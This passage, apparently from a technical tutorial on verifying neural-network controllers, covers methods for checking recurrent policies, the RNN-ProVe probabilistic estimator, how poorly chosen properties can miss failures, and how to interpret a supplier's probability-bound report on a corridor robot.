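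For properties with a step limit, the method first computes a range for each variable, step by step. This is fast, but the ranges can be far too wide. In the paper's small example, the computed range for the network's output is [0, 1] after one step and [0, 3] after three, although the output is always exactly 0. If the ranges don't show whether the property holds, the method encodes all the steps together as a mixed-integer linear program, which gives an exact answer.

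Without a step limit, no algorithm can decide every case. To refute an "eventually" property, the method searches for a run that returns to an earlier state with the same memory before reaching its goal, because that loop can repeat forever. To prove an "always" property, it searches for a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it may return "unknown".

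In one test, a network had to keep a pole within a set angle and its cart near the centre forever. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the method proved this for all four angle limits tested, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a network with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out at 10,000 seconds. The equations of motion were piecewise linear approximations, so these proofs also depend on the model. In a moon-landing task limited to ten steps, the checks took 396 to 553 seconds, about a quarter of the time the previous best method took.

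Such an answer cannot replace a probability, because every action in the corridor can fail and "the robot never crashes" is therefore false for every network, good or bad.

#### Estimating how many histories lead to a bad action

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which estimates how often memory leads to an undesired action in a given situation. During training, RNN-ProVe records which hidden states occur in which situations and trains a classifier to recognise the plausible ones. It then draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest make the network pick the undesired action.

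The table shows the average share of hidden states from which a robot on a grid picks an action that leads to a collision. The comparison method computes the share without sampling, and the margins hold with 99 percent confidence.

| Grid | Comparison method | All hidden states, no classifier | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 |
| 8 by 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
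| 16 by 16 | none within 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 |

Most random hidden states can never occur, so without the classifier the result for the smallest grid is about 17 times too high. Once the classifier is trained, the sampling takes less than 0.03 seconds, while the comparison method takes almost 18 minutes on the 8 by 8 grid. On the largest grid, the margin exceeds the estimate, so the true share could be anything from 0 to 3.4 percent. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations need very large samples, and that the result depends on how well training covered the possible histories.

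The method weights every plausible hidden state equally, however often it occurs in practice, and checks one decision at a time. A share of 13 percent therefore does not mean that 13 percent of runs end in a collision.

### Properties that miss failures

A bound can be correct for the right network but cover a different event from the one the user cares about. Suppose the corridor robot can move forward slowly without risk, passing a stage with probability 0.01 per step and otherwise staying where it is. If it always does this, it reaches the goal with probability 1, but the probability that it gets there within 100 steps is only 0.264. A user who needs the robot to arrive within 100 steps needs a bound on the probability of F≤100 goal.

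An "until" condition can reveal harm along the way that the probability of the final outcome doesn't show. In the sepsis model, the trained network's survival probability is 87.51 percent, but Gross also computed that under any policy at most 46.67 percent of patients survive without ever being in a state of severe organ failure. So under the trained network, at least 40.8 percent of all patients (87.51 − 46.67) survive but are in such a state at some point, possibly on admission.

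Extra conditions on an event can only lower its probability, so they make a requirement for success stricter but make a system seem safer when the event is a failure. The always-a robot crashes with probability 0.0975, but crashes before entering stage 2 with probability 0.05. A step limit has the same effect. Gross and colleagues report a blackout probability of 0.02 within 1,000 steps for an electricity grid. If the risk per step stayed constant, the probability would be about 0.18 within 10,000 steps.

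To check a property, the user can describe a few unacceptable runs and test whether each one violates the property. If one doesn't, the property needs a step limit, an "until" condition or a separate bound for the failure that it doesn't cover.

### Reading one report

Suppose a supplier sends the following report on the corridor robot:

- **Property:** the probability of F goal.
- **Action sets:** {a} in stage 1 and {a, b} in stage 2, where the camera is blurred.
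- **Full range:** 0.25 to 0.9025.
- **Bounds:** 0.76 in the worst case and 0.9025 in the best.
- **Numerical method:** interval iteration, with an error below one in a million.

The action sets are consistent with the bounds, since 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The method is sound, so numerical error is too small to matter. The buyer can now go through the claims that someone might base on this report:

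| Claim | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.75. | Yes, if the model and the action sets are right | The worst case is 0.76. |
| It crashes with probability at most 0.24. | Yes, on the same conditions | Every run in the model ends at the goal or in a crash. |
| It meets a requirement of 0.8. | No | The requirement lies between the bounds, so the robot may pass or fail. |
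| It succeeds with probability of about 0.83. | No | The midpoint has no special meaning, because nobody knows how often the network picks b. |
| Retraining could raise the probability to 0.95. | No | No policy in this model exceeds 0.9025. |
| The guarantee of 0.75 survives if a really succeeds with probability 0.90. | No | The worst case would be 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72. |
| It also covers next month's retrained network. | Only if that network keeps to the action sets | The bounds cover every compliant policy but no others. |

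A buyer who needs 0.8 could ask the supplier to block b in stage 2. That would leave only the question of whether a really succeeds 95 percent of the time.
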